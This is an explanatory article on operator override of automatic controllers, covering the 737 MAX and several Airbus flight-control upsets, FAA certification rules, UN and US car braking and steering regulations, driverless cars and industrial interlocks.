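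The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots, and made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to reassess the 737 MAX and all other US-certified airliners for which they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also called for better ways to validate such assumptions and for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action. A similar issue arose on an Airbus in 2009. An Air France A330 crashed into the Atlantic after ice had blocked its airspeed probes, and French investigators found that the sequence of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem quickly.

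The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and did not analyze the pilots' actions in detail, so it did not determine how well the crews performed. But its criticism of the safety assessment does not depend on that. Robert Sumwalt, then its chairman, said in an NTSB announcement that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reached similar conclusions from its review of the certification process. It found that the FAA's guidance on recognition and reaction times needed updating, although the existing standards had served the industry well for decades. Nobody had selected MCAS for extra scrutiny of how pilots would interact with it, so no tests were designed to examine that interaction. The FAA also had very few human factors experts on its certification staff. Test pilots may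 not know enough about airline operations to notice an unrealistic assumption, and the pilots who evaluate training may not know what the certification analysis assumes.

The panel's most far-reaching proposal was to analyze the airplane and its crew as one system. An airplane's parts may interact in complicated but predictable ways, but a small change can have a very large effect once people have to interpret it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also wanted designers to remove hazards where possible and to rely as little as possible on pilots as the main safeguard.

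### The 2024 rule and what has changed since the accidents

In August 2024, the FAA revised section 25.1309 and several related rules, effective September 26. Much of the revision had been in preparation long before the 737 MAX accidents. Europe adopted an industry working group's recommended changes to section 25.1309 in 2003, and in 2019 the panel urged the FAA to speed up work on its own version. Until 2024, manufacturers in the United States could use guidance from 1988.

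The rule applies more consistent criteria to different systems, so a hazard is less likely to go unaddressed. It adds the "hazardous" class, which European regulators already used, to the FAA's requirements. Manufacturers must also assess how system failures affect structural loads, and list essential maintenance checks among the airplane's mandatory limitations. The rule also covers flight control failures, including jams.

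It mainly addresses latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. These matter for operator override because a broken cutoff switch may stay hidden until a pilot needs it. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the switch has already failed, and a false activation is catastrophic without it, then false activations must occur no more than once in a million flight hours to meet the target for catastrophic failures. Under the new rule, manufacturers must eliminate hidden failures where practical. For those that remain, they must limit both how long the failure can last and how likely the second failure is.

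The new guidance addresses assumptions about pilots more than the rule does, and it also carries out an instruction from Congress to document pilot response times more clearly. If an analysis depends on a crew action, the FAA now expects the manufacturer to verify that the airplane provides the indication the crew would act on, that pilots will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. The manufacturer should also consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. If the result would be severe, the condition may need an alert, and any warning must come while the crew can still prevent a catastrophe. The flight manual must contain every crew action the manufacturer used to justify a lower severity class.

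This would have made Boeing's analysis of MCAS harder to defend, especially the missing alerts. But the guidance is voluntary and leaves much to the judgment of engineers, pilots and human factors specialists. In complex cases they "may need" to confirm their conclusions in a simulator or in flight. The guidance sets no minimum number of pilots for such tests and no standard response time.

The FAA also maintains that calculating the probability of crew errors is not currently feasible. A joint study by the FAA and industry found no suitable method in 2002, but the NTSB thought in 2019 that more rigorous methods had probably become available. The two positions can be reconciled. A precise error rate for a rare emergency may well be impossible to measure, as the figure of 30,000 crews suggests, but a manufacturer can still test whether ordinary pilots recognize a failure when all the alerts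 are present. If there is no good estimate of p, the manufacturer should follow the FAA's general advice on uncertain assumptions, which is to add margin or show that the conclusion holds even if the assumption is wrong.

### The case for relying on trained crews

Designers can reply that no airliner could be certified if the analysis assumed no response from the pilots. When one engine of a twin-engine airplane fails during takeoff, the airplane swings towards the dead engine, and on many types the pilot has to hold it straight with the rudder. Without that response, a single failure could be catastrophic, which the rule forbids. Designers could automate the response, but that would add another controller, and someone would have to deal with its failures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review itself credits aviation's safety record to human capabilities.

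The argument is sound but incomplete. The FAA includes crew procedures among its accepted techniques for making a design safe, but adds that one technique is seldom enough and that crew action should not replace appropriate system design. Engine failure also differs from a false MCAS activation. Pilots practice it regularly in simulators, they can tell from the swing which way to push, and the engine does not appear to recover and then fail again every few seconds. There is good evidence that crews can handle engine failure, and a designer who assumes they can handle an unfamiliar failure should have to produce comparable evidence.

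How much a safety analysis may reasonably rely on the operator's response also depends on how hard it would be to design out the need for that response. Pilots have to deal with engine failures because no practical engine is perfectly reliable. But the 737 MAX already had a second angle-of-attack sensor on the other side of the nose, which the automatic system could have used to detect a faulty reading.

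## How an operator can take control back

Even a controller that compares several sensors can act on false data, so the operator needs a way to stop it. An override may still be of little use in the few seconds or minutes when the operator needs it. Both 737 MAX accident aircraft had switches that would have stopped MCAS, but neither crew regained control.

### What makes an operator override usable

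| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Known | Operators have learned the override and can tell when to use it |
| Reachable | They can get to it while strapped in and still holding the controls |
| Quick | It works before the machine does serious harm |
| Within normal strength | An ordinary operator can apply the force for as long as necessary |
| Effective | It stops the actuator, or gives the operator more control over the machine than the actuator has |
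| Controllable afterwards | The operator can handle the machine with the controller off |

Competing alerts, as on the 737 MAX, can keep operators from recognizing when to act. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated a flight on which water in the airspeed probes caused false readings. One alert would have led the crew to compare their three airspeed displays, but other alerts had pushed it off the screen.

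Speed depends on more than the switch. An override is quick enough if

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(stop) < t(harm)

where t(harm) is the time from the start of the unwanted movement until serious harm. Moving a switch closer to the pilot shortens only the time to act, which is often a small part of the total.

Section 25.143 of the FAA's design standards limits how hard a pilot may have to pull on a conventional control column. For a short time, the limit is 75 pounds using both hands or 50 pounds using one. For prolonged pulling, it is 10 pounds.

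### Overpowering the controller by force

In an aircraft with cables and rods, the autopilot's motor can drive the linkage through a clutch that slips above a set torque. A pilot who pulls hard enough makes the clutch slip and moves the control surface despite the motor. If the clutch slips at torque τ, measured at the column's pivot, and the pilot's hands are a distance ℓ from the pivot, the necessary force is

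F = τ / ℓ

A torque of 60 newton-meters at a distance of 0.75 meters corresponds to a force of 80 newtons, or 18 pounds. A pilot can easily pull that hard with one hand, but the force exceeds the 10-pound limit for prolonged forces, so the pilot still needs to switch the autopilot off.

Pilots apply force to the controls instinctively, without having to diagnose anything, but the force works only on the surface that those controls move. If one degree of stabilizer has as much effect as two degrees of elevator, a pilot with 15 degrees of elevator available can offset at most 7.5 degrees of stabilizer. On a fly-by-wire Airbus, pushing the sidestick hard enough disconnects the autopilot but leaves the envelope protection on.

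Pilots can also apply force by accident. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were busy with a faulty landing gear light when someone apparently bumped the control column and released the autopilot's altitude hold. Nobody noticed the slow descent, and the aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 101 people.

### The quick-disconnect button

Airliners have an autopilot disconnect button on each control wheel or sidestick, so the pilot can press it without letting go. It is the easiest override to reach, and it is the most familiar because pilots use it on almost every flight.

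The main weakness of the autopilot disconnect button is that it disconnects only the autopilot. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand, so the button could not stop it. On an Airbus, the button also gives one sidestick priority over the other, but the computers still apply their limits to that stick's inputs.

Disengaging an automatic controller can itself be dangerous, as when an autopilot has been compensating for ice on one wing. Hot Air's *NTSB* (2023) reports that the pilots of a business jet over New England switched off a stabilizing system in response to cockpit warnings. The jet pitched violently up and then down, fatally injuring a passenger. The NTSB had not yet drawn conclusions about the cause, but the sequence shows why pilots may need to slow down, hold the controls firmly and get everyone seated before they switch off an automatic system.

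### Cutout switches

A cutout switch removes power from the actuator, so it works whether the fault is in a sensor, the software or the wiring. This makes it more dependable than a button that signals a computer to disengage. But the actuator stays where it stopped, so the pilot needs another way to move it back. The Ethiopian crew did not have one once the trim wheel became too hard to turn.

A cutout can disable only the automatic controller and leave the operator's powered controls working. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two cutout switches turned off automatic trim but not the pilots' electric trim. On the MAX, either switch turns off both. The MAX design is simpler for a crew that cannot tell why the trim is moving, because the remedy is the same for any runaway. The earlier design would have let a crew stop MCAS and then trim the nose back up electrically, if they knew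 which switch to use.

### Switching off computers or sensors

Some protections have no off switch of their own, but they stop when they lose the data or computers they need. Airbus's A320 family has three air data reference units, which process measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack. The flight control computers compare data from the three units. If too few units remain usable, the computers change from normal law, which has hard limits, to alternate law, a backup with weaker protections that the pilot can override.

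In December 2012, EASA (2012) issued a flight manual procedure for A320-family aircraft with blocked angle-of-attack probes. If the band on the speed display that marks the start of the protection jumps by more than 30 knots during a maneuver with the autopilot on, the crew should keep one ADR on, turn off the other two, and avoid increasing speed or altitude. The crew does not have to find out which probes are blocked, because with only one ADR left, the computers have nothing to compare it with and leave normal law.

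It is still an awkward way to stop an unwanted movement, because the pilot has to remember that switching off a source of air data removes a flight control function, and nothing about the switch indicates this. The crew also loses the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight directors (guidance symbols on the display) for the rest of the flight, according to a copy of the Airbus bulletin in a pilots' forum thread, *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* (2012).

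### What US rules require

The FAA's 2024 revision rewrote section 25.671, on flight control systems, but did not change the two sections that deal most directly with override, 25.672 and 25.1329.

Under section 25.671, an airplane must be able to continue flying and land safely after any single failure in its flight controls, and after any combination of failures that is not extremely improbable. Probable malfunctions must have only minor effects and be "readily counteracted by the pilot." The FAA defines a probable failure as one it expects to occur at least once in each airplane's life. An override cannot free a jammed surface, so the manufacturer must also show that the airplane can land safely with a surface stuck at any position it normally reaches.

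The earlier text required pilots to be able to deal with these failures without exceptional skill or strength. The aircraft maker Gulfstream asked the FAA to keep that phrase in the rule, but the FAA moved it into its guidance, as part of the definition of continued safe flight and landing. The move makes little difference to automatic functions like MCAS, because section 25.672 still contains the requirement.

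Section 25.672 covers stability augmentation and other automatic or powered systems that an airplane needs to meet the handling rules. Pilots must be able to make an "initial counteraction" to a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by deactivating the system or its failed part, or by moving the flight controls in the normal direction. The manufacturer therefore does not have to provide an off switch if the ordinary controls are enough. After any single failure, the airplane must be safely controllable at whatever approved speed and altitude is most critical for that failure. The rule does not cover what should follow the initial counteraction if the system activates again.

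Section 25.1329 requires quick disengagement controls for the autopilot and automatic throttle that each pilot can reach while operating the control wheel and thrust levers. The autopilot must not create a hazard when a pilot applies force against it, and pilots must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while the automatic throttle is on.

The section also limits how much disengagement may disturb the flight path. In normal conditions, the disturbance must be minor, causing at most a slight increase in workload or some discomfort to the people aboard. In rare or abnormal conditions, it may be "significant," which can include non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

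These sections cover strength and controllability well, but none sets a maximum time in which a pilot must be able to stop an unwanted movement. Section 25.1309 requires information that lets the crew act "in a timely manner," which leaves the time to the safety analysis.

### Three Airbus events

Three events on Airbus aircraft show how much an operator's ability to take control back depends on the time available. Regulators approved these designs under earlier rules and special conditions, so comparing the events with current US rules tests those rules rather than Airbus's compliance.

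| | Qantas 72 (2008) | Lufthansa 1829 (2014) | JetBlue 1230 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A330 | A321 | A320 |
| Altitude lost | 650 to 700 feet, then about 400 feet | About 4,000 feet | About 100 feet |
| Injuries | At least 110 of 303 passengers and 9 of 12 crew | None | 22 of the 124 people aboard |
| Time to recover | About 20 seconds the first time | About a minute to stop the descent, almost an hour to end the protection | 4 to 5 seconds |
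| What restored control | The false command ended and the captain pulled back | Holding the sidestick back, then switching off an ADR | The autopilot |

### Qantas 72

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending incorrect values in short spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011).

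The computers had a filter for this kind of fault. When one angle-of-attack value suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when that period ended, they could accept it as real. The filter still let through faulty data from one of the aircraft's three sources, even though the other two were working correctly.

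The captain pulled back on the sidestick, at first without any apparent effect. FlightGlobal reported that the false command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost all the unrestrained occupants to the ceiling. It would therefore have ended within the three-second delay that test pilots allow in cruise. Seat belts could have prevented most of the injuries, which no button could have done. The ATSB found that at least 60 seated passengers had not fastened theirs.

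A second, milder pitch-down followed almost three minutes after the first. A crew could have switched off the faulty unit in that time, but only if they had identified it among many alerts and knew it could make the aircraft pitch down. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed about an hour later.

The event fits section 25.671 uncomfortably well, because the aircraft could continue flying and land, and the malfunction was far too rare to count as probable. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the ATSB's finding of only one such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. That is about 36 per billion hours, within the limit of 100 per billion for a hazardous failure condition, though a rate based on a single event is very uncertain. Airbus redesigned the software that processed angle of attack. Changing the software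 was the right response because pilots could not have reacted in time. Investigators never established why the unit sent false data.

### Lufthansa 1829

On November 5, 2014, an A321 was climbing out of Bilbao for Munich when one angle-of-attack sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees and, a minute later, another at 4.6 degrees, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. The two readings were plausible and nearly the same. The third sensor worked normally, so comparing all three made it look like the faulty one.

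The protection begins at a threshold angle of attack that depends on speed, and this threshold fell as the aircraft climbed and flew faster. SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* explains that the threshold was 0.3 degrees below the recorded angle of attack when the autopilot disconnected at the top of the climb. The computers therefore lowered the nose. Normally that reduces the angle of attack and the protection relaxes, but a frozen sensor's reading stays the same however far the nose drops, so the nose-down command continued.

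With the protection active, the sidestick commands an angle of attack directly. Centered, it commands the threshold angle, and fully back, it commands the maximum angle. If s is how far back the stick is, from 0 to 1, the commanded angle is roughly

α(command) = α(threshold) + s · (α(maximum) − α(threshold))

The aircraft stops pitching down once this angle matches the frozen reading. This probably explains why the captain could eventually fly level by holding the stick about two-thirds of the way back. This worked only after about a minute, when the computers had rejected the data from the healthy third ADR because it differed from the other two. A forum post, *A330/A340 EAD (AoA PROBES)*, reports that even full back stick did not correct the pitch-down, but it may be describing the period before the computers rejected that data.

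The crew could now keep the aircraft level, but they could not trim it or engage the autopilot. They exchanged messages with Lufthansa's maintenance staff, who first suggested switching off ADR 3. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* reports that this had no effect because ADR 3 was the healthy unit and the computers had already rejected it. Maintenance later realized that the other two sensors had probably frozen, and suggested switching off ADRs 1 and 2, or perhaps only ADR 2.

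According to the interim report of Germany's accident investigator, the BFU, the crew switched off ADR 2 at 8:59, almost an hour after the trouble began. The flight controls changed to alternate law, the crew no longer had to hold the stick back, and the automatic trim and autopilot worked again. They continued to Munich. In this case, switching off one unit had fewer drawbacks than switching off two under the 2012 procedure would have had.

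Every pilot knew how to use the sidestick, but it only partly overrode the controller, and the complete override was little known. Section 25.672 accepts movement of the normal controls as an initial counteraction, and in this case the sidestick kept the aircraft flying long enough for people on the ground to work out the rest. They had time because the aircraft was high enough. It lost 4,000 feet in about a minute, and at that rate an aircraft at 3,000 feet would hit the ground in about 45 seconds.

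### JetBlue 1230 and the A320 directive

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), reports minor injuries to four flight attendants and 18 passengers. The crew diverted to Tampa.

BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* says the nose dropped for four to five seconds before the autopilot, which stayed on throughout, corrected it. The French agency thought the drop had probably happened during a switchover between the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. Pressing the autopilot disconnect button at once would have removed the function that was about to bring the nose back up. The pilots could also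 have switched off an ELAC, but they would first have had to work out which one was faulty.

Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), issued on November 28, told airlines to return one type of ELAC to its previous software before the next flight, either by loading that software or by replacing the computers. It warned that software version L104 left these computers vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. EASA and the FAA made the change mandatory the same day.

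ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* gives the approximate number of aircraft worldwide. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change. The FAA estimated three hours of labor for each, at a cost of $255, not counting parts. The directive was therefore cheap for each aircraft, though disruptive because airlines had to do the work before flying again.

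The cause of the JetBlue event is uncertain. The NTSB recorded a concern about software design as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, still described the ELAC malfunction as a possible factor. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus blame the switchover rather than solar radiation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The two explanations may be compatible, because corrupted data could make one computer fail and the other take over.

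Regulators could act without settling this. Section 25.671 requires that an aircraft be able to fly safely after any single failure, and a design fails that requirement if one computer malfunction can break the aircraft's structure. A pilot might have no time to prevent the damage, so the only reliable remedy was to remove the software before takeoff.

### Should the operator always be able to override?

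Designers cannot foresee everything. This argument for soft limits also supports an unconditional override, which works in every state of the machine. The Lufthansa aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute because its automatic controller had wrongly detected a stall. A single switch to alternate law might have let the crew solve in seconds a problem that took them almost an hour.

The same switch would let pilots cancel a protection that was working correctly. In 2009, the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407 responded to a stall warning near Buffalo by pulling back, and kept pulling when the stick pusher activated to lower the nose. All 49 people aboard and one person on the ground died. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes an Air France A321 that lost speed on approach to Paris without the crew noticing. The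 protection activated, and there were no injuries or damage. Startled pilots who had just switched it off could have been in serious danger.

The balance depends on how often each kind of activation occurs. Suppose that there are n justified activations and f false ones, that crews wrongly cancel a share w of the justified ones, and that they cancel a share c of the false ones in time. If each mistake does as much harm as each successful cancellation prevents, the override helps only when

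f · c > n · w

If justified activations are 100 times as common as false ones, and crews cancel half of the false ones in time, an override does more good than harm only if crews wrongly cancel fewer than one justified activation in 200. The override should be easy to use if the protection often acts on false data, and hard to use by mistake if the protection is nearly always right. In an event like Qantas 72, crews have almost no chance of cancelling the false activation in time, so an override would add risk with almost no benefit.

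Accidental or panicked use of the override switch is easier to prevent than misjudged use. A guard over the switch keeps an elbow or a loose object from moving it, and a clear alert warns both pilots that the protection is off. Requiring two separate actions gives a frightened pilot a moment to reconsider, but it also delays a pilot who is right to override. An industrial machine's emergency stop can avoid much of this trade-off because stopping usually makes the machine safer, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying.

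A better design than a simple on-off choice would let the pilot overcome a false activation immediately with the normal controls, and use a guarded switch to remove the protection for longer. That switch should leave as much other automation working as possible. The pilot could then override the system in every case, but some protections would be harder to remove than others.

### Gradual and partial release

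Designers can also soften the handover by blending the two commands. If u(c) is the controller's command and u(p) is the pilot's, the actuator receives

u = (1 − λ) · u(c) + λ · u(p)

where λ rises from 0 to 1 over a time T. An autopilot holding 40 pounds of force could hand it over across four seconds, at 10 pounds per second, so the pilot would feel the load grow and could trim it away.

During a gradual handover, however, a faulty controller keeps part of its authority. If the controller moves a surface at a steady rate r, and λ rises evenly over the handover time T, the surface moves a further rT/2. For a stabilizer moving at 0.27 degrees per second, as MCAS moved it, a four-second handover adds only about half a degree. For an elevator moving at 10 degrees per second, even a one-second handover adds five degrees, which could be enough to injure people. Gradual release therefore suits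 slow actuators and routine disengagement. When a pilot is pulling hard against a fast movement, the controller should disengage at once.

Another option is to release only one axis, such as pitch, and leave the controller controlling roll. This would suit a fault like Lufthansa's, which did not affect roll, and it leaves the pilot with less to do. Similarly, on some Boeing 737s, a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough on the column takes control of pitch while the autopilot continues to control roll.

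After a partial release, the pilots may not realize which parts are still automatic. In 1994, the captain of an Aeroflot Airbus A310 let his teenage son sit at the controls over Siberia. The boy held the control wheel against the autopilot for about 30 seconds, and the autopilot released the ailerons while keeping its other functions. A light came on without a sound, and the pilots did not notice. The aircraft rolled into a steep bank and crashed, killing all 75 people aboard. The warning for a partial release should be at least as clear as the one for a full disconnection and should name the axis that the pilot now has to control.

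## Rules for cars and industrial machines

A safe state is a condition that a machine can reach quickly and stay in without harming anyone. For most industrial machines, this means standing still with the power off, so a worker can switch off a lathe and walk away. A magnetic crane is an exception because it drops its load in a power cut. A car has a safe state only sometimes, since it can stop safely in a parking space but not in the fast lane of a highway or on a railroad crossing. An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state, so a pilot who switches off a controller still has to fly the aircraft.

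Whether a machine can safely stop largely determines whether the operator or the controller should have final authority. Where stopping is safe, a stop command can take priority whoever or whatever gives it, and a mistaken stop usually only reduces production. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe command, so designers have to decide whether to trust the pilot's judgment or the controller's. In a car, braking usually reduces the danger, but unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision.

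Suppose two cars are traveling at the same speed when the one in front suddenly slows by Δv. If the driver behind reacts after a time t and then brakes in the same way, the gap shrinks by

Δv · t

If a car brakes from 60 km/h (37 mph) to a complete stop, and the driver behind brakes the same way after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the gap between them shrinks by 25 meters. If the car in front brakes for only one second at 5 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 7.5 meters. A driver following 20 meters behind would therefore collide in the first case but not in the second, so it is valuable for the driver in front to be able to cut false braking short.

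### Emergency braking under UN Regulation 152

Many countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom and European Union members, approve cars under shared UN regulations. One of these, Regulation 152, covers automatic emergency braking. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft, reproduces the regulation and would require such systems on new car models from November 2027.

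Under Regulation 152, the system must work at least between 10 and 60 km/h for cars ahead, and between 20 and 60 km/h for pedestrians and cyclists. When it detects an imminent collision, it must command braking of at least 5 m/s², roughly half of what good tires allow on a dry road. It must also warn the driver through at least two of sound, sight and touch. If the car is closing on another too fast for the system to avoid a collision, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before the braking, unless the system could not have anticipated the collision in time.

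The driver can interrupt automatic braking with "any positive action" that shows awareness of the emergency, such as kick-down (pushing the accelerator to the floor) or using the turn signal. Ordinary pressure on the accelerator does not have to interrupt it, so the system may brake while the driver is pressing the pedal lightly. The UN regulation for trucks and buses, in a version on EUR-Lex, lets the driver override the braking at any time through a "conscious action," such as steering or kick-down.

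Pressing the accelerator to the floor (kick-down) is an imperfect sign of awareness, because a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may do the same. The system would then stop braking when the driver most needs help. Steering and using the turn signal are less ambiguous. Manufacturers choose which actions count and must give the list to the organization that tests the car. The clause does not require them to give it to drivers, so drivers may not know that the turn signal can cancel emergency braking.

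Regulation 152 also leaves drivers room to steer around an obstacle. A car with maximum deceleration a has to start braking at least v/(2a) seconds before impact to avoid a stationary obstacle. To swerve around it, the car has to move sideways by a distance y at lateral acceleration b, which takes about √(2y/b) seconds. If a is 9 m/s², b is 7 m/s² and y is 1.8 meters, the times are:

| Speed | Latest time to brake before impact | Latest time to swerve before impact |
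|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0.62 seconds | 0.72 seconds |
| 60 km/h | 0.93 seconds | 0.72 seconds |
| 80 km/h | 1.23 seconds | 0.72 seconds |

Below about 46 km/h, it is too late to swerve by the time the system has to brake, so braking takes no option away from the driver. At higher speeds, an attentive driver might still be about to change lanes when the system has to brake. The regulation's limits fit this pattern. A lightly loaded car must avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to 42 km/h, but a car travelling at 60 km/h is allowed to hit one at up to 35 km/h.

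Manufacturers may provide an off switch for the automatic braking system, but the switch must require at least two deliberate actions and must not work above 10 km/h. A yellow light stays on while the system is off, and the system comes back on the next time the driver starts the car. The regulation's introduction adds that false braking should not be so common that it encourages drivers to switch the system off.

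### The US standard and its deadline

By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) limits when automatic emergency braking can be turned off in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* prohibits manufacturers from providing a control that puts the system in a mode where it no longer meets the standard, except in police vehicles. The system may also switch off in a low-range four-wheel-drive setting, in tow mode, or when the driver activates another system that would interfere with it. In most cases, it must come back on each time the driver restarts the car.

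FMVSS 127 has no clause like the one in UN Regulation 152 on interrupting automatic braking. In its tests with a car ahead, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, unless cruise control is on, so the tests do not cover a driver who keeps pressing. Manufacturers can apparently let kick-down (pressing the accelerator to the floor) cancel the braking, but they do not have to. The UN approach seems better on this point, because a driver who can interrupt one false activation has less reason to want the system off for the whole trip.

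The US standard also requires more of the brakes. A car must avoid hitting a stationary car at up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. By the rough calculation above, a car at 80 km/h has to start braking about half a second before the driver's last chance to swerve around the obstacle. This gives some support to the manufacturers' objection that the standard would make cars brake unpredictably.

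The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large manufacturers, sued in January 2025 to block the standard. The court paused the case the following month while the government reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The alliance calls the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to a Reuters report carried by Boursorama (*Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

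The compliance date for automatic emergency braking is September 1, 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main date to September 1, 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which 2025 models had trouble at high speeds and in low light. The deadline remains 2029 unless NHTSA adopts the change, although some trade publications described it as already extended. The proposal would also add procedures for checking that a system detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*.

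### Evidence of false braking

NHTSA opened an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle in the road. The article *NHTSA*, in the truckers' magazine Land Line, reports that some of the trucks came to a complete stop in their lane and that the investigation is still open. A driver has time to interrupt braking that lasts this long. Truckers have also told regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails on curves set off false braking.

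Passenger cars have had similar problems. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months, or fewer than one per thousand cars. Many of the complaints came from drivers using cruise control or other driver assistance. Complaints can reveal a problem but not how common it is, because many drivers never complain and the same car may brake falsely more than once.

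If 250 million vehicles each braked falsely once a year, about one false activation in 10,000 would have to injure someone to cancel out the estimated 24,000 injuries prevented. Most false activations are probably far less dangerous than that, but those that stop a heavy truck on a highway may not be.

FMVSS 127 limits false braking mainly through track tests. In one, the car approaches a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and the system must add less than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking, which still allows it to slow the car by almost 9 km/h every second. A steel plate can confuse radar, but the test does not measure how a camera reacts to shadows. Regulation 152 instead requires the manufacturer to assess a list of situations in which the system might react falsely. This assessment can cover more causes, but it depends more on the quality of the manufacturer's analysis.

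### Steering and driver assistance

Under UN Regulation 79, the driver must always be able to override steering systems that correct the car's course or keep it in its lane. Turning the wheel against a lane-keeping system must take no more than 50 newtons of force (about 11 pounds), so a driver can override it easily, without finding a switch or knowing why the car is turning. By comparison, the FAA allows an airliner's control column to require up to 50 pounds of force for a brief one-handed pull.

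Regulation 79 also requires a light to come on for at least a second when a system makes a corrective steering movement. A lane-keeping system must show a warning within 15 seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel, enough time for a car at 100 km/h to travel more than 400 meters. It must add a sound by the 30-second mark and, if the driver still does not respond, switch off within another 30 seconds.

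UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that combines steering with speed control while the driver remains responsible. The driver's inputs have priority, and the system must monitor whether the driver is paying attention. Besides the owner's manual, manufacturers must provide free information about the system's abilities and limits, and they must not describe it in a way that misleads customers about what it can do. Boeing played down MCAS by describing it to regulators mostly as part of an older function. Exaggerating a system's abilities can also be dangerous, because a driver who believes that a car can drive itself may not be ready to override it.

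UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on suitable highways and the driver may look away from the road. A driver who is looking away could easily knock the wheel by accident, so steering input must exceed a threshold of force and duration before it takes effect. The regulation also allows the system to reduce the effect of driver input that would cause an imminent collision. The car must indicate whether the system is on, whether it has failed and when the driver needs to take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system may begin a controlled stop after ten seconds.

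The driver's power to override the system therefore weakens as the driver pays less attention. This is reasonable, but it makes a clear display of the system's status more important, because the same light touch on the wheel may steer the car in one mode and do nothing in another.

### Cars without a driver

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, have auditors check how they manage safety, and monitor the vehicles in use. The rules do not cover driver assistance.

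The forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognize one another's approvals, but those in the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, do not have to. Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they would take effect in roughly one month, whereas an official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027. January is more likely for the 1958 version, because that agreement gives governments six months to object.

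A driverless car may have passengers but no operator. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars without manual driving controls. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a passenger might interfere with the driving system by pressing a pedal, accidentally or deliberately. NHTSA still expects passengers to have some way to tell the car to stop, but Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* points out that the proposal does not require a standard control.

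When a passenger asks the car to stop, the driving system can look for a safe place instead of braking immediately. This helps on a highway but is little use if the system has failed to notice a pedestrian. The proposal gives the system's judgment more weight than the passenger's. That may well be right for most trips, but a standardized stop control would still help passengers and rescue workers, who may never have been in that model before.

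### Interlocks and emergency stops

The logic of a guarded industrial machine can be very simple:

run = start command AND guard closed AND NOT emergency stop

Designers can make a machine block start commands while its guard is open, however good the worker's reason, because they know the machine is safe when it is stopped.

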